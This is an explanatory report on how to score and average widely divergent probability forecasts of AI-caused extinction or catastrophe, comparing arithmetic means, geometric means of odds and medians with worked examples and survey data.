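# Averaging extreme probability forecasts about advanced AI: when compromise improves a forecast and when it distorts it

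## What is a calibrated probability, and how far apart are forecasts about advanced AI?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across most intellectual work, are often given as a single probability. The best known is p(doom), the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently powerless. Estimates from people in the field cover nearly the whole scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% from Yann LeCun and about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is also at about 50%, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are close to 100%.

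Anyone who has to act on such numbers may want to settle somewhere between them. Averaging forecasts can produce a better forecast than most of those that went into it, or a number that nobody's evidence supports. To tell which has happened, we need ways to measure the distance between two probabilities and to judge whether a probability was any good.

### Probability, odds and log odds

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that expresses how strongly a forecaster expects an event. Odds express the same expectation as the probability divided by one minus the probability. A probability of 25% gives odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

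| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

Log odds are useful because new evidence changes them by addition. Suppose a forecaster learns something that is ten times as likely to turn up if the event is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, she should multiply her odds by ten. That would take her from 0.1% to about 1%, or from 50% to about 91%. The second change is much larger in percentage points, but the evidence is equally strong and the log odds rise by 2.3 in both cases. Percentages therefore make differences near the ends of the scale look small. For example, 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point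 apart, but in log odds they are slightly further apart than 50% and 90%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events to which she gives a 20% chance happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, because a single forecast has no frequency to compare it with. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) illustrates the difference with predictions of heart disease. Calibration concerns how close a patient's predicted risk is to the true outcome, and discrimination concerns whether the patient at greater risk is given the higher predicted risk.

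A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. Anna gives every event a 50% chance. She is perfectly calibrated because half of the events happen, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ben gives 50 of the events a 90% chance, and 45 of them happen. He gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them happen. He is as well calibrated as Anna, and his forecasts are far more useful. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from machine-learning classifiers, similarly warns that a predictor can reach a small calibration error with uninformative probabilities.

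Anna's calibration also depended on a lucky choice of questions. If only 10 of the 100 events had happened, her constant 50% would have been badly calibrated. A constant 10% would have been calibrated, but it would not have distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't.

### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, which makes it possible to compare forecasters over many events. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

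Averaged over their 100 events, Anna's Brier score is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.09, so the score reflects a difference in discrimination that a check of calibration alone would miss. But Brier scores can mislead when events are rare. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that someone who always states the base rate *q*, the share of events that happen, scores *q*(1 − *q*). If one event in a hundred happens, that score is 0.0099, which looks much better than Ben's 0.09 but requires no knowledge of any particular event.

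The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits it to a 1952 proposal by Good and defines it as minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower is again better. The 20% forecast scores −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the event happens and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it does not.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. A rule that scored people by the probability they had given to the actual outcome would not be proper, because anyone who believed 60% would do best to claim 100%. The two rules differ in how they penalize confident forecasts that turn out wrong. The table shows each rule's penalty for giving a low probability to an event that happened.

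| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999998 | 13.82 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, her Brier penalty is already so close to the maximum that a lower forecast would have added almost nothing. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty grows by another 2.3 each time the forecast is lowered by a further factor of ten, without limit. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it gives people a reason to think hard before stating such a probability.

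*The problem with the Brier score* goes further and argues that the Brier score can favour the wrong forecast for rare events. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 0.1% a year, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 0.3%. The second has the size of the risk roughly right, while the first has called the disaster impossible. But 0% is only 0.1 percentage points from the truth and 0.3% is 0.2 points away, so the Brier score on average favours the first. The logarithmic score gives the first forecaster an infinite penalty if the disaster happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two rules for low-probability events and concludes that the choice should fit the task, and that the Brier score may be adequate where overconfidence is less dangerous. Forecasts of extinction plainly don't meet that condition.

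When two forecasts miss the true chance by the same amount, the logarithmic score favors the one closer to 50%. If the true chance is 10%, for example, forecasts of 5% and 15% get the same Brier score on average, but the 15% forecast gets a better logarithmic score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* describes this as a reward for erring on the side of caution. So if a study using the logarithmic score finds that cautious forecasts do better, the choice of score may explain part of the result.

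### How far apart the forecasts are

Surveys of AI researchers give the broadest picture. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the next round, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says that across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten invitations received a reply, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies.

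The main source for comparing kinds of forecaster is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. A little over half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about two years. The rest were experts, many of them recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved.

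Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants could win prizes for good written arguments. The peer-reviewed account is *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

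Rewarding accuracy was harder because participants could not wait until 2100 for a bonus, and no one could receive one after human extinction. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored better the closer they came. Rose Hadshar gives the resulting medians for AI in a post written with the institute. Extinction here means a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

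| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

As the target year gets later, the groups' forecasts of extinction get closer together in log odds but further apart in percentage points. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030, about 37 by 2050, and about 8 by 2100. Odds are nearly equal to probabilities when both are this low, so the odds differ by similar factors. Between the 2030 and 2100 forecasts, the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

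The tournament's figures for extinction from AI alone, 0.38% and 3%, are easy to confuse with the 1% and 6% in FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which are the median chances of extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and disease. The 3% comes from only 29 people, and the experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, according to a passage of the tournament's report that a reader quotes beneath the announcement.

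Reciprocal scoring may not show which group to trust. The best fifth of superforecasters on that measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of experts gave 0.24%, both well below the medians for their whole groups. But the expert figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but this may be because they know one another. Hadshar points out that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent much time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts' views.

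The gap also persists when both groups assume that powerful AI will arrive. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or were transforming the world just as profoundly. Under that assumption, the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among domain experts. Disagreement about whether such systems will arrive can therefore explain only part of the difference.

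More recent forecasts are closer together, at least for catastrophe. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article reports the survey's medians from late spring 2026. Experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.4%. The corresponding figures in 2022 were 12% and 2.13%. The newer survey used a different panel, so the gap may have narrowed because different people answered, rather than because anyone changed their mind.

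### What "extreme" and "middle" mean

In 2023 FRI brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI. At the start, the sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. In odds, these are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 333. The rest of this report uses these two forecasts as its running example. Existential catastrophe includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so the forecasts are not exactly comparable with the tournament's figures.

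People may call forecasts like these extreme because they are near 0 or 1, or because they are far from other people's forecasts. A 0.1% forecast for extinction by 2100 is extreme in the first sense but fairly ordinary among superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%. A 50% forecast is in the middle of the scale, but it would be extreme in the second sense in almost any of the groups above.

The "middle" can mean the 50% mark or a point between two forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the typical attendee at a public event on AI risk at Harvard arrived with an estimate between 40% and 60%. That range is at the centre of the scale and is about ten times the median of the researchers surveyed in 2023. If the two forecasts are 0.1% and 25%, every number between them is below 25%, so someone who answers 50% because the sceptics and the concerned disagree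 has doubled the higher forecast.

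## What number lies between two forecasts, and which should be used?

The halfway point between 0.1% and 25% depends on the scale. It is 12.55% in percentage points and about 1.8% in log odds. These answers come from the two most common opinion pools, which are rules for combining several probabilities into one. People who study forecasting disagree about which to use.

### The arithmetic of three pools

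The arithmetic mean of probabilities, or linear pool, adds the forecasts and divides by their number: (0.1% + 25%) / 2 = 12.55%.

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, takes three steps:

1. Convert each forecast to odds, here 1/999 and 1/3.
2. Multiply the odds and take the root that matches the number of forecasts. For two forecasts this is the square root, and √(1/999 × 1/3) = 1/54.7.
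3. Convert the result back to a probability. Odds of 1 to 54.7 are a probability of 1/55.7, or 1.8%.

Averaging the log odds gives the same answer. The mean of −6.91 and −1.10 is −4.00, which corresponds to 1.8%.

Each result moves the two groups equally on one scale, probability or odds, and unequally on the other. To reach 12.55%, both groups move by about 12 percentage points, but the sceptics multiply their odds by 143 while the concerned group divides its odds by 2.3. To reach 1.8%, both groups change their odds by a factor of 18, but the sceptics move by less than two percentage points and the concerned group by 23.

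Both pools can give more weight to forecasters who deserve more trust. The weights add up to 1 and multiply the probabilities in the linear pool and the log odds in the logarithmic pool.

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are listed in order. The median of two forecasts is usually defined as their arithmetic mean, so it gives no third answer in the running example. With three forecasts, the median can differ from both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. For forecasts of 1%, 1% and 60%, the median is 1% and the arithmetic mean is 20.7%. The odds are 1/99, 1/99 and 1.5, and the cube root of their product is 0.0535, which converts to a probability of 5.1%. The table shows what happens when one of the three forecasters gives a more extreme answer.

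| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 60% | 20.7% | 5.1% | 1% |
| 1%, 1%, 99% | 33.7% | 17.8% | 1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 60% | 20.3% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0%, 1%, 60% | 20.3% | 0% | 1% |

When one forecaster drops from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of 20, and the median stays the same. A minority of high answers can also raise the mean without moving the median much, which is how surveyed AI researchers could have a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

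### Why the geometric mean needs rescaling, and why zero is a veto

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds gives results that don't add up to 100%. For the chance of catastrophe, it gives √(0.001 × 0.25) = 1.58%. For the chance of no catastrophe, where the forecasts are 99.9% and 75%, it gives 86.56%. The total is only 88.14%, although one of the two outcomes must occur. Dividing both results by 88.14% brings the total to 100% and turns 1.58% into 1.79%, the same answer as the geometric mean of odds. The answers match because the division doesn't change the ratio between the two results, which already equals the geometric mean of the two forecasts' odds.

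A comment on *Aggregating forecasts*, a post by the researcher Jaime Sevilla, uses a weather forecast to illustrate the problem. Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 95.2% and 4.8%, and rescaling the first pair to add up to 100% gives the same result. Sevilla had treated the two means as rival methods, and he then added a note accepting that rescaling makes them the same.

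The method is similar with more than two outcomes. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) take the geometric mean of the forecasts for each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, and then divide each mean by the sum of all the means.

The logarithmic pool multiplies forecasts together, so if one forecaster gives an outcome 0%, the pool also gives it 0%, however many others think it likely. Similarly, if one forecaster gives an outcome 100%, the pool gives it 100%, unless another forecaster gives it 0%. In that case, the outcome and its alternative both have a geometric mean of zero, and no rescaling can make them add up to 100%. Dietrich and List avoid this by requiring every forecaster to give every possible world a probability above zero.

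Sometimes one forecaster's zero should veto an outcome. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people who start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Each then gives zero probability to the sequences that contradict what she saw. Heads followed by tails is the only sequence that neither has excluded, so the logarithmic pool gives it 100%, which is correct. The linear pool gives it one third and spreads the rest over two other sequences, each of which one observer knows to be false.

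The zeros in this example are based on observations, but a forecast of 0% for an AI catastrophe can't be, because nobody has observed anything that rules one out. If Yann LeCun's 0% were taken literally in the pool, it would still make the combined forecast 0%, whatever everyone else in the field predicted.

### Evidence before or after pooling

Suppose both sides in the running example see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each side could revise its forecast before we pool the two, or we could pool the forecasts first and then revise the result.

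| Pool | Revise, then pool | Pool, then revise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39.0% | 58.9% |
| Logarithmic | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Revising the two forecasts first gives 0.99% and 76.9%, and their arithmetic mean is 39.0%. Averaging them first gives 12.55%, which the same evidence raises to 58.9%. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order because multiplying both odds by ten also multiplies the square root of their product by ten. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List point out that without it, anyone who controls when evidence comes out can influence the group's conclusion through its timing.

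Alex Mennen, who defends the linear pool in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers the property a defect. Mennen argues that new evidence should change how much we trust each forecaster, because some will have expected it more than others. A pool that keeps the same weights ignores that information.

The running example supports this argument if we assume that one of the two forecasters is right and begin with an even chance for each. The concerned forecaster gave the new evidence about 3.2 times as high a probability as the sceptic did, so the chance that she is right rises from 50% to 76%. If we weight the revised forecasts of 76.9% and 0.99% accordingly, we get 58.9%, the same as when we pooled before updating. So the linear pool also passes the test, provided its weights change with the evidence.

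### Merging outcomes

The linear pool has a consistency of its own. We can pool the probabilities of two exclusive outcomes and add the results, or let each forecaster add her probabilities first and then pool the sums, and the answer is the same. Mennen shows how the logarithmic pool fails this test. Exactly one of the events A, B and C will happen, and three experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
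|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The three events are symmetric, so each should get one third, and the linear pool gives that. The geometric mean of odds gives A 32.5%. B and C get the same, so the total is only 97.5%. Pooling "A or B" as a single event gives 67.5%, which is more than the 65% from adding the pooled probabilities of A and B.

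A reader suggested rescaling the three results to add up to 100%. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions we asked. It would be 32.5% if we asked only about A and 33.3% if we also asked about B and C, even though the experts' views of A were the same.

The effect can be larger in forecasts about AI, where the future can be divided up in many ways. Suppose the sceptic gives 0.1% to a catastrophe, 29.9% to advanced AI without a catastrophe and 70% to no advanced AI. The concerned forecaster gives 25%, 65% and 10%. If we pool only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the logarithmic pool gives a 1.8% chance of catastrophe. If we pool all three outcomes, it gives 2.2%, even though neither forecaster has changed her mind about the chance of a catastrophe.

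Some critics doubt that a good pool should be consistent in this way. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives an example in which Mr. X asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, Mr. X has good reason to ignore that person's view of Nixon's residence too. A pool that uses only the probabilities for the residence discards this information.

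### Why no rule has every attractive property

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no pooling formula can pass both tests. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes both tests as demands that a calculation give the same result whether it is done before or after pooling, so the conflict between them is surprising at first. A theorem that Dietrich and List credit to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) helps to explain the conflict.

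Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, and the pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual forecasts for that event, as consistency under merging requires. For two exclusive events A and B, the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the pooled probability of A plus that of B. Each forecaster's probability for "A or B" is also the sum of their probabilities for A and B. The pooling rule must therefore turn sums of forecasts into sums of results, and for numbers between 0 and 1 only a weighted sum does that. If the pool must also match the forecasters whenever they all agree, the weights must add up to 1, which makes the rule a linear pool. With fixed weights, a linear pool gives different answers depending on whether the forecasts are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence, as in the example above, unless one forecaster has all the weight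 and there is no compromise.

Linear pooling also conflicts with another attractive property, preserving independence. Suppose two forecasters agree that two events are independent. One gives each event a 10% chance and the other gives each a 50% chance, so their probabilities for both events together are 1% and 25%. The linear pool gives 30% to each event and 13% to both. If the events were independent in the pooled forecast, the chance of both would be 30% × 30%, or 9%, so pooling has introduced a dependence that neither forecaster believes in. Dietrich and List report that logarithmic pools also fail to preserve independence in some cases. But they doubt that a pool always should, since two events may be independent in someone's forecasts by accident, not because of any view about their causes.

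Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, therefore treat such properties as a wish list and ask what the pooled number is for. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Lindley, Genest and Zidek go further and argue that a pooled forecast is not any one person's belief, so we have no reason to expect it to behave like one.

### How pools and scoring rules match

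We can also choose a pool based on how the combined forecast will be scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that for each proper scoring rule, one pool guarantees the largest improvement over copying a randomly chosen forecaster, whether or not the event happens. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) adds that any pool satisfying certain natural conditions corresponds in this way to some proper scoring rule.

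The linear pool matches the Brier score, and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic score. The table applies this to forecasts of 0.1% and 25%, where lower scores are again better.

| Score and forecast | If the catastrophe happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, random pick (average) | 0.780 | 0.031 |
| Brier, 12.55% | 0.765 | 0.016 |
| Logarithmic, random pick (average) | 4.147 | 0.144 |
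| Logarithmic, 1.8% | 4.021 | 0.018 |

In both cases, the pooled forecast improves the Brier score by 0.0155 and the logarithmic score by 0.126. In a comment on Sevilla's work, Neyman concludes from this result that our reasons for preferring one scoring rule should also influence our choice of pool. Anyone who sees no important difference between 0.01% and 1% loses little by using the linear pool. For extinction that difference matters a great deal, which counts in favor of the logarithmic pool. However, the guaranteed improvement is only relative to picking one of the forecasts at random, so it doesn't show whether 1.8% or 12.55% is closer to the truth.

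### The record on resolved questions

Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because of external Bayesianity and its response to extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider's forecast drops to 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% with the insider's first forecast and 0.33% with the second. Sevilla thinks the result should reflect such a large difference in the insider's evidence.

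He also cites Satopää and colleagues (2014), who compared ways of combining forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, although a version that pushed the combined forecast further toward 0 or 1 did better still.

A larger comparison comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events. A forecaster who writes as Simon M took 847 questions that had resolved as yes or no, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. He pooled the forecasts in several ways, once with more weight on recent forecasts and once with equal weights.

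| Pool | Brier, recent weighted more | Logarithmic, recent weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds came first and the arithmetic mean last in every column, including those that use the Brier score, for which the arithmetic mean has its guarantee. But the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of pool. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved every pool's Brier score by at least 0.013, while switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved it by at most 0.008. When Simon M later looked at 330 more recent questions, the Brier scores were 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the arithmetic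 mean.

A plain geometric mean of probabilities, without rescaling, did slightly better than any of these on the 847 questions, with a Brier score of 0.114. Simon M attributes this to Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, because skipping the rescaling lowers every forecast. Sevilla found that the method did worse when he reversed every question so that yes became no. Its advantage disappeared in a later test, and he withdrew his suggestion to use it.

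Mennen offers a different explanation for the whole ranking. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the arithmetic mean. If the forecasters were underconfident, any pooling method that gave more extreme results would have scored better, and Metaculus forecasts had been underconfident before 2020. Sevilla checked this by moving both averages away from 50% by whatever amount gave each its best score. They then tied on the Brier score, but the geometric mean of odds still did better on the logarithmic score. He acknowledged that this is weak evidence because he chose the amounts after seeing the outcomes.

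The comparison is also weak evidence about a pair like 0.1% and 25%, because Simon M's calculation placed every forecast between 1% and 99%, so none was as low as the sceptics'. The two averages differ most when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. In Sevilla's simulations of ten forecasters, the averages typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when the forecasts lay between 10% and 90%, and by up to 18 points when they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%. Seaver (1978) had groups of four answer trivia questions and found the two averages about equally good, but the forecasts lay between 5% and 95%, where any difference would have been hard to see.

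### When one forecaster is right and we don't know which

Mennen's main argument for the linear pool rests on the assumption that one expert has a sound model that takes account of everything relevant, the others add nothing useful, and we cannot tell which expert is which. To get the probability of the event, we then multiply each expert's forecast by the chance that she is the one with the sound model, and add the results. With two experts and an even chance for each, this is the arithmetic mean.

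The running example makes a strong assumption by giving the two groups an even chance of being right. If the concerned group had a 10% chance of being right and the sceptics 90%, the linear pool would give 2.6%. With about a 7% chance for the concerned group, it would give 1.8%, the same as the unweighted logarithmic pool. Someone who accepts Mennen's model but finds 12.55% too high is implying that the sceptics are more likely to be right.

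Mennen also questions whether an extreme probability shows strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. The first gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, and the second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second must be claiming to know something remarkable about the coin, even though the first's forecast for that sequence is more extreme. Similarly, a sceptic who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% may have strong evidence against it, or she may have started with a very low probability and seen nothing to change it.

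A reader answered with the example of a lottery. Nine people correctly put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a very good investment. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader pointed out that the opposite conclusion could be right for the same ten numbers. The ten people might instead be estimating your chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here we should listen to the tenth person, but we can't tell this case from the lottery by looking at the numbers alone.

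Other conditions favor the logarithmic pool. In a simulation that another commenter posted beneath Mennen's essay, every expert watches the same stream of evidence but stops at a random moment. Those who watch longer know everything the others know and more, and their forecasts tend to be more extreme because they have seen more evidence. The best forecast would copy the expert who stopped last, but nobody knows who that is. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, and it beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. Mennen accepted that the model gave "compelling reasons" for the result.

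### Probabilities used in decisions

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection to Sevilla's default. Scores such as the Brier score measure accuracy, but people often want a probability to help them decide what to do. In his example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and the other is worth 500 with some probability and otherwise nothing. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%.

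| Pool | Probability of the prize | Expected value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | 25.25 | the gamble |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 1% | about 5 | the certain 10 |

Ord thinks the gamble is the better choice. His argument gets stronger if the second expert says 0.0000001% instead of 0.1%. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%, and the gamble would then be worth only about 5 even if the prize were 500,000. It seems wrong that one expert's doubts should outweigh such a prize when another expert gives it a 10% chance. The two averages can also lead to different decisions about precautions against AI. Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk of catastrophe and cost 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is put at 12.55%, but not if it is put at 1.8%.

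Expected value alone doesn't establish that the arithmetic mean is right. It tells us to multiply the prize by its probability, and if the best estimate from all the evidence were 1%, the gamble would be worth only 5. Ord's conclusion also requires assuming, as he says he usually does, that one of the two estimates is correct and that each is equally likely to be the correct one. Under this assumption, which is Mennen's model again, the expected value is half of 50 plus half of 0.5, or 25.25.

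Another of Ord's examples shows that averaging probabilities can mislead even under this assumption. Two experts put the chance that an institution fails in any given year at 10% and 0.1%, and we want to know how long it will last. The arithmetic mean of 5.05% implies an expected lifetime of 19.8 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100. But the experts' figures imply 10 years and 1,000 years. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is 505 years, which we get by averaging the two lifetimes rather than the two probabilities.

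Averaging the yearly chances goes wrong because it keeps the estimate fixed at 5.05%, even though each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate. After 20 years without a failure, the chance that the 10% expert was right has fallen from 50% to 11%, and the average chance of failure in the next year has fallen from 5.05% to 1.2%.

Sevilla argued that the pool should not depend on the decision, because there is one best probability given everything the forecasters have told us. He thought the spread of the forecasts matters when we can gather more evidence, because it shows how much we could still learn.

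### How one forecaster can decide the result

Each average has a weakness that the other lacks. The table shows groups of ten forecasters in which nine agree.

| Ten forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 50% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nine at 25%, one at 1 in a billion | 22.5% | 4.5% | 25% |
| Nine at 25%, one at 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 25% |

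In the first row, one person supplies 98% of the arithmetic mean, which would stay above 5% even if the other nine had all said one in a billion. So one careless or exaggerated answer can determine the arithmetic mean for a rare event. In the second row, one person's confident denial cuts the geometric mean of odds from 25% to 4.5%, and in the third it cuts the estimate to zero. One of ten forecasters can add at most 10 percentage points to an arithmetic mean, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Log odds have no limit in either direction, so one forecaster can pull the geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%.

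Which weakness matters more depends on where the extreme numbers come from. In another of Ord's examples, one expert says 50% and another says less than one in a trillion. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who took part in the discussion, objected that people with decent records would almost never disagree so widely. He added that he would give the tiny number a lot of weight if the expert were willing to bet on it. Ord replied that scientists often calculate a probability of one in a trillion from a model and report it as their own, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Forecasters can't back their numbers on AI extinction with bets, so they risk nothing by stating a probability of one in a million, and the logarithmic pool would give that number great influence.

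When a group includes badly calibrated outliers, Sevilla advises leaving them out if possible and otherwise using a method that is robust to them, such as the median. This works in all three rows above. But the median would also disregard the forecast of the one person who had searched the virus database.

### What the forecasters have to know for each pool to be right

After these exchanges, Sevilla kept the geometric mean of odds as his default for forecasts in which people have weighed everything they know, including one another's arguments. He now recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other. These assumptions could be that advanced AI will grow out of current methods and that it will come from copying human brains into computers. Only one of them can be right, so the linear pool applies, with each model weighted by the probability of its assumption.

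The logarithmic pool makes most sense when forecasters have the same evidence and interpret it differently. Dietrich and List argue that its properties are most convincing in this case: if people who share all their evidence reach the same probability, the group should adopt it, and if they all learn something new, it should not matter whether they learn it before or after their forecasts are combined. A comment beneath *Aggregating forecasts* explains that when two forecasters share only part of their evidence, averaging their log odds counts the shared part once in full and each forecaster's private evidence at half its strength. That is about right if the private evidence is slight, or if each forecaster overrates it by a factor of two.

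Otherwise, the average loses evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg show this with a coin whose bias is unknown. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and a colleague sees 30 heads in 100 other tosses. Together you have seen 100 heads in 200. If you both state how likely each possible bias is and combine your answers with the logarithmic pool, the result is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. It is correctly centered on 50% but reflects only half the data. The linear pool does worse, because it peaks near 70% and 30% when the combined data point to 50%.

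Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, discuss a more general result for people who start from a common prior. Except in trivial cases, a linear pool that gives everyone some weight cannot match the result of updating on their forecasts by Bayes' rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg nevertheless think Baccelli and Stewart's argument gives the logarithmic pool only limited support, because other pools share the advantage on which the argument relies.

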